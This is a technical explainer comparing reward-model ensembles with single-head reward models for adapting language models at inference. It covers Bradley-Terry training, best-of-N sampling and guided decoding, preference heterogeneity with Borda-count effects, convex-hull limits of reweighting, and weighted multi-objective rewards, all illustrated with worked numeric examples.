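# Reward-model ensembles for adapting language models at inference, compared with single-head reward models

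## Reward models, reward heads and how they are used at inference

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm uses that number to determine which responses to make more likely. At inference, when a trained language model is answering someone, developers can use the number to select or steer the answer without changing the language model.

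Most reward models give each response one score, regardless of who the user is. Some systems instead use an ensemble, which produces several scores from several small output layers or several whole models and combines them with weights. Changing the weights can change which response ranks highest, so one system could serve both a user who wants terse answers and a user who wants patient ones, without retraining. Compared with one good score, an adapted ensemble might more accurately predict which of two given responses a user prefers, and it might give users better responses when it selects or steers them. Prediction accuracy is much easier to test, but a good result on it does not guarantee better responses.

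### From comparisons to a score

The usual training data are pairwise preferences. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, which leaves a record of three texts: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. To turn such records into scores, developers rely on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y), and sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

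P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

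The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing on its own. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) points out that a reward model trained this way can rank candidates, but its scores don't show whether any of them is acceptable. On a hard prompt, the top-ranked candidate may only be the least bad one.

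### The backbone and the head

A standard reward model has two parts. The backbone is a large pretrained language model, which processes the prompt and response together and produces a long list of numbers, its internal representation at the last token. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) Call that list φ(x,y). The reward head is a small layer on top that turns the list into one score, usually by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up:

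r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y).

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes this form because it represents a preference as a direction in space. The vectors φ and w each have 2,048 entries for the Gemma-2B backbone and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the difference φ(chosen) − φ(rejected) points in broadly the same direction as w, the head ranks the two responses as the annotator did.

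Suppose φ had only two entries, the first tracking thoroughness and the second friendliness. (Real entries have no such labels.) Two responses explain why leaves change colour. Response A is thorough but dry, with φ = (0.9, 0.2), and response B is friendly but thin, with φ = (0.4, 0.8). A head with w = (2, 1) gives A a score of 2×0.9 + 1×0.2 = 2.0 and B a score of 1.6, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(0.4), or 0.60. The loss is −log 0.60 = 0.51 if the annotator chose A and 0.91 if they chose B. One training step on the A-over-B comparison, with a learning rate of 1, adds 0.40 × (0.5, −0.6) to w. This changes w to about (2.20, 0.76) and raises the probability for A to 0.66.

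Another head on the same backbone, with w = (1, 2), scores A at 1.3 and B at 2.0, which reverses the original head's ranking of the same inputs. Averaging the two heads gives exactly the scores of a single head with w = (1.5, 1.5). Any weighted sum of linear heads on one backbone is likewise equivalent to one linear head, so once the ensemble weights are fixed, an ensemble of this kind can't produce a ranking that a single head could not. Its advantage is that changing the ensemble weights gives a different head after training, with little computation.

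### Where several scores come from

The most direct way to build an ensemble is to train several reward models separately, each with its own backbone. Their representations can then differ as well as their heads, but each added model increases the compute needed for training and inference.

An ensemble needs far fewer parameters when its heads share one backbone. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) put 100 heads on a two-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, which added 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%. All the heads train on the same comparisons. To keep them from converging, the method, HyRe, adds the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head's output. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nothing else in the training pushes the heads apart, and that in some settings they may collapse and compute nearly the same function.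 After training, HyRe uses a few labelled comparisons from the target user to decide how much weight each head gets.

Developers can also train each head to score a named attribute. ArmoRM, a widely used model from 2024, has heads for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArmoRM's training corpus holds 569,000 samples with ratings on 19 attributes, though each sample has ratings for only some of them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a further small network in ArmoRM that weights the attributes according to the prompt. The weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for everyone who asks the same question, and ArmoRM gives each response a single score that does not vary by user.

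### Best-of-N and guided decoding

The simplest use of a reward model at inference is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N responses to the prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Here are four responses to the question about leaves, with scores from the two heads above.

| Response and its φ | Head (2, 1) | Head (1, 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
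| A, thorough and dry (0.9, 0.2) | **2.0** | 1.3 | 1.65 |
| B, friendly and thin (0.4, 0.8) | 1.6 | **2.0** | 1.8 |
| C, some of each (0.65, 0.6) | 1.9 | 1.85 | **1.875** |
| D, little of either (0.1, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Best-of-4 returns A under one head, B under the other, and C under a uniform ensemble, which gives both heads equal weight. Whichever reward model is used, best-of-N can't return a good response if none of the N samples is good.

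Guided decoding uses the reward model earlier, while the response is still being written. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step. Guided decoding shifts those probabilities towards continuations that the reward model scores highly, so it can reach responses that the language model would rarely produce on its own. However, it requires scores for unfinished responses, and an ordinary reward model is trained on finished ones. The RLHF textbook mentions guided decoding only in connection with process reward models, which learn to score intermediate steps of reasoning and can therefore be used to prune weak branches of a search.

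### Two readings of disagreement

Is C the right answer in that table? It depends on why the two heads disagree.

When two reward heads disagree, they may be imperfect measurements of the same preference. Their errors then partly cancel when averaged, and the response with the highest average score is the sensible choice. This is the traditional case for ensembles in machine learning, and Lee and colleagues accept it where the training data determine the task. But one head may match the preferences of a botany student and the other those of a six-year-old's parent. In that case the disagreement isn't error, and averaging can give both people their second choice, so it is better to find out who is asking.

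A Bradley-Terry probability of 0.60 for A could describe one judge who wavers, or ten judges of whom six always prefer A and four always prefer B. The formula cannot distinguish the two cases. Lee and colleagues use a known result that adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and then choosing the larger total reproduces the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly, so the model can describe a population of people who each choose firmly. They use this only as motivation and do not claim that their heads reproduce such a population.

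There is decent evidence that people's disagreements have some structure. Wang and colleagues studied HelpSteer2, where several annotators rate the same response from 0 to 4. On helpfulness, 43% of the examples had ratings at least two points apart, and in 28% the ratings fell into separate clusters. In MultiPref, where several annotators compare the same pair of responses, annotators preferred opposite responses in 46% of the pairs. On harmlessness, by contrast, judgements were fully consistent for 87% of the examples, which is hard to explain if the annotators were just careless.

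A cluster of low ratings on one response does not show that the same people would object to the same thing in the next response, and user-specific weights are useful only if they would. Reward heads may also disagree for different reasons than people do, since heads trained on the same pooled data may differ mainly because their random initializations differ.

### Three kinds of shift

A reward model can fail when conditions differ from those in training, and whether new weights could fix the failure depends on the kind of difference.

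Under preference shift, the target user ranks responses by different standards from those reflected in the training data. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, test this with 2,830 questions. For each one, a language model wrote one response that meets a particular user's stated criteria and another that deliberately misses them. Human raters gave both kinds an average of at least 4.55 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but gave the responses that miss the criteria only about 1.5 for meeting them. The best model reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area, where guessing gives 50%. The models in the main comparison were given no information about the user, so this figure measures how far general standards of quality match a particular user's preferences.

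Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the standard of judgement stays the same. For example, a reward model trained on short chat replies might have to score a forty-page research report, which readers still want to be accurate and relevant. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tested this case and found that conventional reward models that did well on general benchmarks did poorly on such reports, which it attributes to a lack of training on them. New weights seem unlikely to help much here, because every head on a shared backbone depends on the same φ, and if φ doesn't capture what matters in a long report, no head can take it into account.

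Optimisation-induced shift comes from using the reward model itself. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N responses, and a larger N makes it more likely that one of them has a high score by mistake. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this on tasks with checkable answers, where the accuracy of some reward models' selections levelled off or fell as N grew. Researchers call it overoptimisation when measured reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or drops.

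### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the standard test of reward models, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, covering ordinary chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning. A model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. In many pairs, there is a verifiable reason to prefer the chosen response, such as a bug in the rejected code. This was a deliberate change from older preference test sets, where annotators disagreed so much that accuracy could not exceed 60 to 70%.

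*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In every domain except ties, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

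Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report scores on both benchmarks for models that return a single score:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, extended data | 97.8 | 86.5 |

Part of the drop between the columns comes from having to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A model that is right on 96.4% of pairs would beat all three about 90% of the time if its errors were independent. The rest of the drop presumably comes from harder material. The bottom two rows are a useful comparison for gains reported for ensembles, because both are plain Bradley-Terry models whose lead comes from their data. They were trained on 26 million carefully filtered comparisons, and the extended version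 also used some discarded ones with the labels flipped. In a comparison from June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) still lists the 84.1 model as the best scalar reward model on RewardBench 2. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a higher score for a different type of system, which combines a language-model judge with written criteria and executable checks.

### Why accuracy is only a proxy

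Reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can give different best-of-N results, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, while best-of-N depends mostly on mistakes at the top of the ranking. If the botany student's true order for the four responses is A, C, B, D, a reward model that swaps A and C gets five of the six pairs right, and so does one that swaps B and D. Best-of-4 gives the student the second-best response with the first model and the best response with the second.

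Noam Razin and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a reward model which ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one as the training signal in RLHF. *RRC* (2026) found a similar gap in practice. Reward models that write out their verdicts ranked responses much better than conventional ones trained on the same data, but brought only marginal gains as a reward in reinforcement learning.

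Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict the performance of reward models in use. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from one language model, on seven sets of tasks that lean towards mathematics, code and factual questions. The scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the selected responses. When 17 reward models were used in RLHF training instead, the scores predicted the results only roughly, and models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similar results.

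For personal preferences, however, Ma and colleagues ran best-of-16 with six reward models and compared the models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking by the quality of the responses they selected. A language-model judge rated that quality against each user's criteria. The rank correlation was 0.26. They call the relationship strong, and it was stronger than for the two older personalised test sets they tried. But with only six models, shuffling the order at random could easily produce a correlation of 0.26.

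## What a single reward score cannot represent

The argument for replacing one reward score with several has four premises: people rank the same two responses differently, each person's rankings are consistent, the reward model's input doesn't identify whose judgement it is predicting, and its single score determines which response everyone gets. If all four hold, some users will keep getting responses they like less, however much data the developers collect.

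### Short answers and long ones

Suppose every training comparison sets a short answer against a long one, and that 60% of annotators always choose the short answer while 40% always choose the long one. A single-head reward model sees the prompt and the responses but not the annotator, so the best it can do is predict 0.6 for the short answer every time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that means a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The average loss is

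−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 ≈ 0.67 nats

The single-head model's loss is only slightly below the 0.69 nats it would get by guessing 50% every time (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), so it has learned almost nothing. If its input included the annotator's group, its loss could get arbitrarily close to 0. Its overall accuracy of 60% is misleading because it ranks every pair correctly for the majority and every pair wrongly for the minority.

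### MiCRo's lower bound

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, set out to prove this in general. They assume that the annotators fall into K groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. For any reward function r that gives one score per prompt and response, their Theorem 3.2 states:

L(r) ≥ 2ρK · E_x[ Var_k( E_π[p_k] ) ] + H.

- L(r) is the average loss.
- ρ is a minimum share: for every prompt, each group makes up at least a fraction ρ of the people judging it.
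- p_k is the probability that group k prefers the first of two responses, and E_π averages it over pairs of responses that the language model π writes for the prompt.
- Var_k is the variance of those K averages, counting each group equally, and E_x averages over prompts.
- H is the average uncertainty in the groups' own choices, which is 0 if every group always chooses firmly.

The variance term comes from disagreement between groups, and H comes from inconsistency within them. H would remain even if the model were given everyone's group, so only the variance term results from using a single score.

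Unfortunately, the variance term in the theorem is always zero. Shen and colleagues draw both responses independently from the same language model, so chance alone decides which comes first, and on average every group prefers the first one half the time. The K averages are then all 1/2. The trouble enters at the first inequality in the proof, which averages over response pairs before it compares the groups. Skipping that step leaves a valid bound in which the variance is taken pair by pair:

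L(r) ≥ 2ρK · E_{x,pairs}[ Var_k(p_k) ] + H.

In the 60/40 case, K is 2, ρ is 0.4, H is 0, and the two probabilities are 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.25. The repaired bound is then 0.4 nats, while the true value is 0.67 nats, so the bound is correct but loose.

If the same 60/40 split came instead from a single group of people who waver, the variance would be 0 and H would be 0.67, and knowing the annotator would not help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on when data can separate such cases. One comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but two are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the types of people in the population. So a dataset that doesn't record which comparisons came from the same person can't show whether the premise of consistent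 disagreement holds.

The bound also concerns loss, and a model can have excess loss without misranking anything. Suppose two groups of equal size prefer the short answer 90% and 60% of the time. The best single model predicts 75%, and its average loss is about 0.06 nats higher than that of a model that is given the group. The single model still ranks the pair correctly for both groups, and best-of-N would pick the same response for everyone.

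Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give an argument about the choice itself. A system picks one of two responses and then meets a random user. In the 60/40 case, always picking the short answer satisfies 60% of users. Picking it 60% of the time satisfies only 52% on average, and now everyone is disappointed some of the time. A system that meets the user before choosing can satisfy them all. With p_h for the probability that user h prefers the first response, and E for the average over users,

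E[max(p_h, 1 − p_h)] ≥ max(E[p_h], 1 − E[p_h]).

So choosing after seeing the user is never worse on average, and it is better only if some users lean one way and some the other. In the 90/60 example, both sides equal 0.75.

### Hidden context and Borda count

With only two kinds of answer, a single score favors the one most annotators prefer, but with more, its ranking is less intuitive. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

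Halpern and colleagues prove that, at the minimum of the loss, a response with a higher Borda count (its average actual win rate) always has a higher score. The derivative of the loss with respect to each response's score must be zero at that point, so each response's average predicted win rate equals its Borda count. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a higher Borda count requires a higher score.

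Now add a third answer to the example, a padded version of the long one that everybody likes less than the original.

| Answer | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Long | 2 | 1 | **0.7** | **0.31** |
| Long and padded | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The long answer now comes first. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer it to the short one, but only 40% do. The short answer would beat either rival in a head-to-head vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists missing such winners among the known failures of Borda count. Because the long answer is nobody's last choice, it isn't obvious here that the ranking should agree with the majority, although *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes that principle as obvious. Letting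 a padded copy that nobody wants decide the ranking is harder to defend. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially relevant to language models, which tend to write the same answer in many versions.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that each response's score can be set independently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that seems to contradict it, which is that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the majority on each pair is then one person's choice, so the result seems to guarantee agreement with the labels but not with the population.

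Borda count also doesn't account for how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which badly hurts the few who need it. They prove that no method can, in general, recover the average benefit of each response from comparisons alone, and this limit also applies to ensembles. However, if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the single score still ranks responses by average benefit.

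They also measured the effect on real data, in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They tested it with jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |

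The combined model is worse at each task than the model trained for that task. Siththaranjan and colleagues partly fixed this without an ensemble by training a single model to output a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide where the two kinds of label conflict. Ranking responses by a pessimistic score from that distribution, instead of the average, cut one version's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% and left its helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. But each response still gets the same pessimistic score for every user.

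### Telling one model about the user

All these results concern a model whose only inputs are the prompt and the responses, but developers can add others. If the input includes information z about the user, the model computes r(x, y | z) and can rank the short answer first for one person and last for another. MiCRo's bound then no longer applies, because it assumes that each prompt could come from any group, and an input that identifies the user leaves only one. A single network with a single head could reduce the loss in the 60/40 case to nearly 0. Disagreement between people is therefore a reason to give the system information about the user, but it isn't by itself a reason to build an ensemble.

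There is some evidence that showing an evaluator the user's profile helps it judge responses for that user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator compared responses written with and without the profile. It preferred the response written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it could not see the profile, and in 54.8% when it could. Substituting a scrambled profile removed 57% of that drop, so over half of the drop depended on the profile fitting the user.

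Reward models have had more trouble using information about individual users. Ma and colleagues warn that adding a raw profile to the input of a standard reward model can make it less accurate, because the model never saw profiles in training. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models, of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with each user's past comparisons in the input. On UF-P-2, a dataset of constructed users who value different qualities in a response, a model without user information was about 50% accurate, and the models with past comparisons were 52 to 53% accurate. The researchers then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" throughout each history, so that it described a user with the opposite tastes. On average across their datasets, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. Yet accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data was above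 97%, so the models were using the history for something, perhaps to recognise users by the questions they had asked.

Using the same comparisons to directly adjust a weight matrix inside the model raised accuracy on UF-P-2 to about 75%. Each past comparison changes the matrix so that responses resembling the chosen one score higher. This is still one model with one reward head, so the poor results from putting comparisons in the input reflect how these small models process them rather than a limit on what a single-head model can represent.

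### A weighted sum of linear heads is one linear head

A shared-backbone ensemble leaves the input alone and changes the head instead. Averaging the two heads for the question about leaves gave a single linear head, and the same holds for any K linear heads h₁, …, h_K with a user's weights w₁, …, w_K:

Σ w_k (h_k·φ) = (Σ w_k h_k)·φ.

A developer could compute the head in brackets once for a user, store it and delete the ensemble without changing any of that user's scores. With equal weights for everyone, the ensemble's loss can't fall below 0.67 nats in the 60/40 case either.

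Any advantage must therefore come from giving different users different heads, chosen from a restricted family. The restriction helps because labels are scarce. An unrestricted head has thousands of entries, so a great many heads will fit five comparisons from a user but give different predictions for other comparisons. A head chosen from mixtures of a few plausible heads is much less likely to predict those wrongly, provided that one of the mixtures suits the user.

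The shared representation φ also limits the choice. Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained without distinguishing users and refitted only its last layer to ten comparisons from each new simulated user, but it did no better than the unadapted model. They also trained a model with a separate head for each rater, so that its 32 shared features had to account for the raters' differences. That model reached about 70% after the same ten comparisons. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing users fail to capture how users differ. That may be right, but ten comparisons may also be too few to refit a whole layer.

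### Nonlinear heads

If each head is a small nonlinear network f_k, the weighted sum is no longer a head of the same kind, and a mixture can rank responses in a way that none of its members does. Suppose φ contained only the length ℓ of an answer in thousands of words. One head scores √ℓ, which rises with length, and another scores −ℓ, which falls with length. Their average is highest at 250 words. With a weight of 2/3 on the first head and 1/3 on the second, the highest-scoring length is 1,000 words. A mixture of linear heads on ℓ could only give the highest score to the longest answer or the shortest.

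HyRe, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses fixed random networks, so its mixtures need not reduce to a single linear head on φ. The combined score is still w·F, where F = (f₁, …, f_K) is the list of the K outputs, so it is one linear head on K features. A single network containing all the f_k would compute exactly the same scores. This holds even if every member has its own backbone, although the single network would then be as large as the whole ensemble.

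### Non-negative weights and the convex hull

HyRe restricts the family further by requiring nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For linear heads, the combined head is then a weighted average of the originals, and the set of all such averages is their convex hull. The hull of two heads is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle.

In the question about leaves, the heads are (2, 1) and (1, 2), where the first entry rewards thoroughness and the second friendliness. Their hull is the line segment between them, so every mixture gives each quality at least half as much weight as the other. A user who cares only about friendliness needs the head (0, 1), which ranks response D (0.1, 0.3) above response A (0.9, 0.2), but every mixture in the hull ranks A above D. Weights of −1/3 and 2/3 would produce exactly (0, 1), but the rule excludes them.

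If all the heads prefer one response to another, so does every non-negative mixture of them, whether or not the heads are linear. A developer might welcome this where all the heads rank a safe answer above a dangerous one, because no user's weights could reverse that ranking. But if a user disagrees with all the heads about a pair, that user's labels can never correct the ranking. Lee and colleagues defend restricting the weights to non-negative values as a good trade-off when labels are few, because it limits how far a handful of comparisons can skew the weights. They accept that reweighting can't recover a target outside the ensemble's span, the larger set of reward functions that weights of any sign can produce.

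The restriction to non-negative weights affects Luo and colleagues because they obtain their heads from a statistical decomposition that leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary. The decomposition could as easily produce a head that penalises humour as one that rewards it, and a positive weight cannot reverse the sign. They therefore note that both versions of each direction need considering. If an ensemble includes every head and its negative, non-negative weights can produce any linear combination of the heads, but they can also reverse the ranking of pairs on which all the original heads agreed.

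Agreement among heads also does not prove that people agree. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a linear head fitted to everyone's comparisons can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and reversing a unanimous pair may let it fit the others better. If every head reverses the same pair, no non-negative weighting of the heads can restore the annotators' order.

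## Combining rewards with weights the user sets

When reward heads score named qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, users can set the weights themselves, so the system doesn't have to infer them from comparisons. The usual way to combine the scores is still a weighted sum, which is simple. But the weights may not have the effect the user intended, and some responses never rank first, whatever the weights are.

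### The target distribution

To limit overoptimisation, most methods don't maximise the weighted reward alone but also penalise moving away from the original language model. Let π_base(y|x) be the probability that this model writes response y to prompt x, and let R(x,y) = Σ w_i r_i(x,y) be the weighted reward. The aim is the distribution π that maximises

E_π[R(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_base).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_base) over responses drawn from π. It is 0 when the two distributions are equal and grows as they separate, and β sets the price of that separation. The solution is

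π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives R = β log(π*/π_base) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π_base and leaves β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its highest, 0, when π = π*.

This example reuses the four responses about leaves, with their thoroughness and friendliness values as the two rewards, and assumes the language model writes each response equally often. If a user sets the weights to 0.7 for thoroughness and 0.3 for friendliness, the weighted rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.69, 0.52, 0.635 and 0.16. With β = 0.1, their probabilities are 57%, 10%, 33% and 0.3%. With β = 1, they are 30%, 25%, 28% and 17%, so the weights have little effect.

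Best-of-N, with R as the reward, approximates this target. It can only choose a response among the N samples, so it never raises a response's probability more than N-fold, and N limits the departure from the language model much as β does. Changing the weights also takes little compute, because the system scores each response once per objective and then only has to re-rank the responses.

Guided decoding approximates the target one token at a time. Computing the next token's exact probability would mean multiplying its probability under π_base by the average of exp(R/β) over all the ways π_base might finish the response, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Calculating that average takes far too much computation. An earlier method, ARGS, scores the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, which was never trained to score partial responses. Another, Transfer-Q, writes and scores a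 short continuation for each of ten candidate tokens, which is slow.

### Scoring one token at a time

In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) train a reward model that scores tokens directly. Their autoregressive reward model has the form of a language model, so it assigns a probability π_r to every possible next token. The reward of a whole response is the sum of the logarithms:

r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t),

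where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Training uses the same comparisons and essentially the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model, so annotators don't have to mark individual tokens.

Requiring the reward to be a log-probability doesn't, in principle, restrict how it can compare responses to a prompt. Subtracting log Σ_y exp r(x,y) from any reward function r turns it into a log-probability, and the subtracted term is constant for each prompt, so comparisons between responses don't change.

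For several objectives, Xu and colleagues train one such model for each and combine them at every step:

π(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_base(y_t | x, y_<t) · Π_i π_r,i(y_t | x, y_<t)^(w_i/β).

Here is one step for the question about leaves, with invented probabilities, β = 1 and only three possible first words:

| Next token | Language model | Thoroughness model | Friendliness model | Combined, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Combined, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
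|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorophyll | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Great | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Because | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The system samples a token from the combined column, appends it to the response and repeats the calculation. Each token takes one pass through the language model and one through each reward model.

This procedure does not sample exactly from π*, because it rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once for the whole response. Suppose the language model and the reward model both give first tokens P and Q a probability of 0.5. The language model can write only one continuation after each, to which the reward model gives a probability of 0.5 after P and 1 after Q. With β = 1, π* gives the response starting with P a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. Sampling token by token gives each 1/2, because the reward model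 gives the lower probability only after P has been chosen. A reward model could learn to give P itself a lower probability, but the training loss depends only on the total for each response and doesn't require this.

The approximation seems to work well in practice. On 300 prompts from a standard set of dialogues, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's response in 65% of cases and ARGS's in 26%. Against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the language model on the comparisons, GenARM won 48% and lost 45%. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 131 seconds for Transfer-Q. It also beat best-of-16 at all three sizes of language model tested, although best-of-16 generates sixteen responses for every one it returns.

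Xu and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. In GPT-4's evaluation, the trade-offs between the two were about as good as those from rerunning reinforcement learning for every set of weights. They were better than those from Rewarded Soups, which fine-tunes one language model per objective and averages the models' parameters.

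### Rewards on different scales

A weight of 0.5 on each of two rewards gives them equal influence only if their scores vary by similar amounts. *reward-lens* (2026) measured the typical score difference between preferred and rejected responses in two public reward models. The difference was 4 to 10 units in Skywork-Reward v0.2 and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM.

Suppose a developer combines two such models, and they rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, the first by a margin of 6 units and the second by 0.06. With equal weights of 0.5, the weighted margins are 3 and 0.03, so the first model's preferred response is chosen. If a user raises the second weight to 0.9, the weighted margins are 0.6 and 0.054, and the choice stays the same. The choice changes only when the second weight exceeds 0.99, so almost every setting gives the same result for this pair.

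Score differences from two Bradley-Terry models share a unit, the log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. The size of a difference reflects how reliably annotators agree, which is different from how much the objective matters. If 95% of annotators agree on which response is shorter and 60% agree on which is more helpful, the score differences are 2.94 and 0.41. Equal weights then give brevity about seven times as much influence as helpfulness.

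Dividing each reward by its standard deviation over a large, fixed set of responses puts the rewards on a comparable scale. Doing this separately for each prompt is riskier. On a harmless question, all the candidate responses have nearly the same harmlessness score, so dividing by that tiny spread would make random differences in the score count as much as a real danger does on other prompts.

Xu and colleagues set their coefficients so that the helpfulness coefficient plus 0.2 times the harmlessness coefficient equals 1. The harmlessness coefficient therefore rises from 0 to 5 as the helpfulness coefficient falls from 1 to 0. The factor of 0.2 looks like a hand-set correction for scale, and it matters for later comparisons with GenARM that leave it out.

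### Balanced responses that no weights select

Even when the rewards share the same scale, a weighted sum can never rank some balanced responses first. Suppose a risky question has three candidate responses, scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. A full but dangerous answer gets (1, 0), a refusal gets (0, 1), and a cautious partial answer gets (0.45, 0.45). Whatever weights the user sets, the partial answer scores lower than at least one of the other two.

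| Weight on helpfulness | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | **0.7** |
| 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.45 | **0.5** |
| 0.7 | **0.7** | 0.45 | 0.3 |

Whatever the weights, the partial answer scores 0.45 and one of the others scores at least 0.5, so the partial answer is never selected. Yet it is Pareto-optimal, because neither of the others beats it on both objectives, and a user who wants some of each might well choose it. A balanced response can have the highest weighted score only if it lies above the straight line between the extremes in a plot of the two rewards. Response C in the question about leaves lies above that line, because its rewards of (0.65, 0.6) are better than the midpoint of A and B, (0.65, 0.5).

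This is an old result in optimisation, which *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (2023) credits to Das and Dennis in 1997, among others. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that the problem can arise even when training networks with only two linear layers. For language models, *ParetoHqD* (2025) calls weighted sums fundamentally unsuitable when the best available trade-offs curve inwards like this, but it says only that such curves may occur in alignment tasks.

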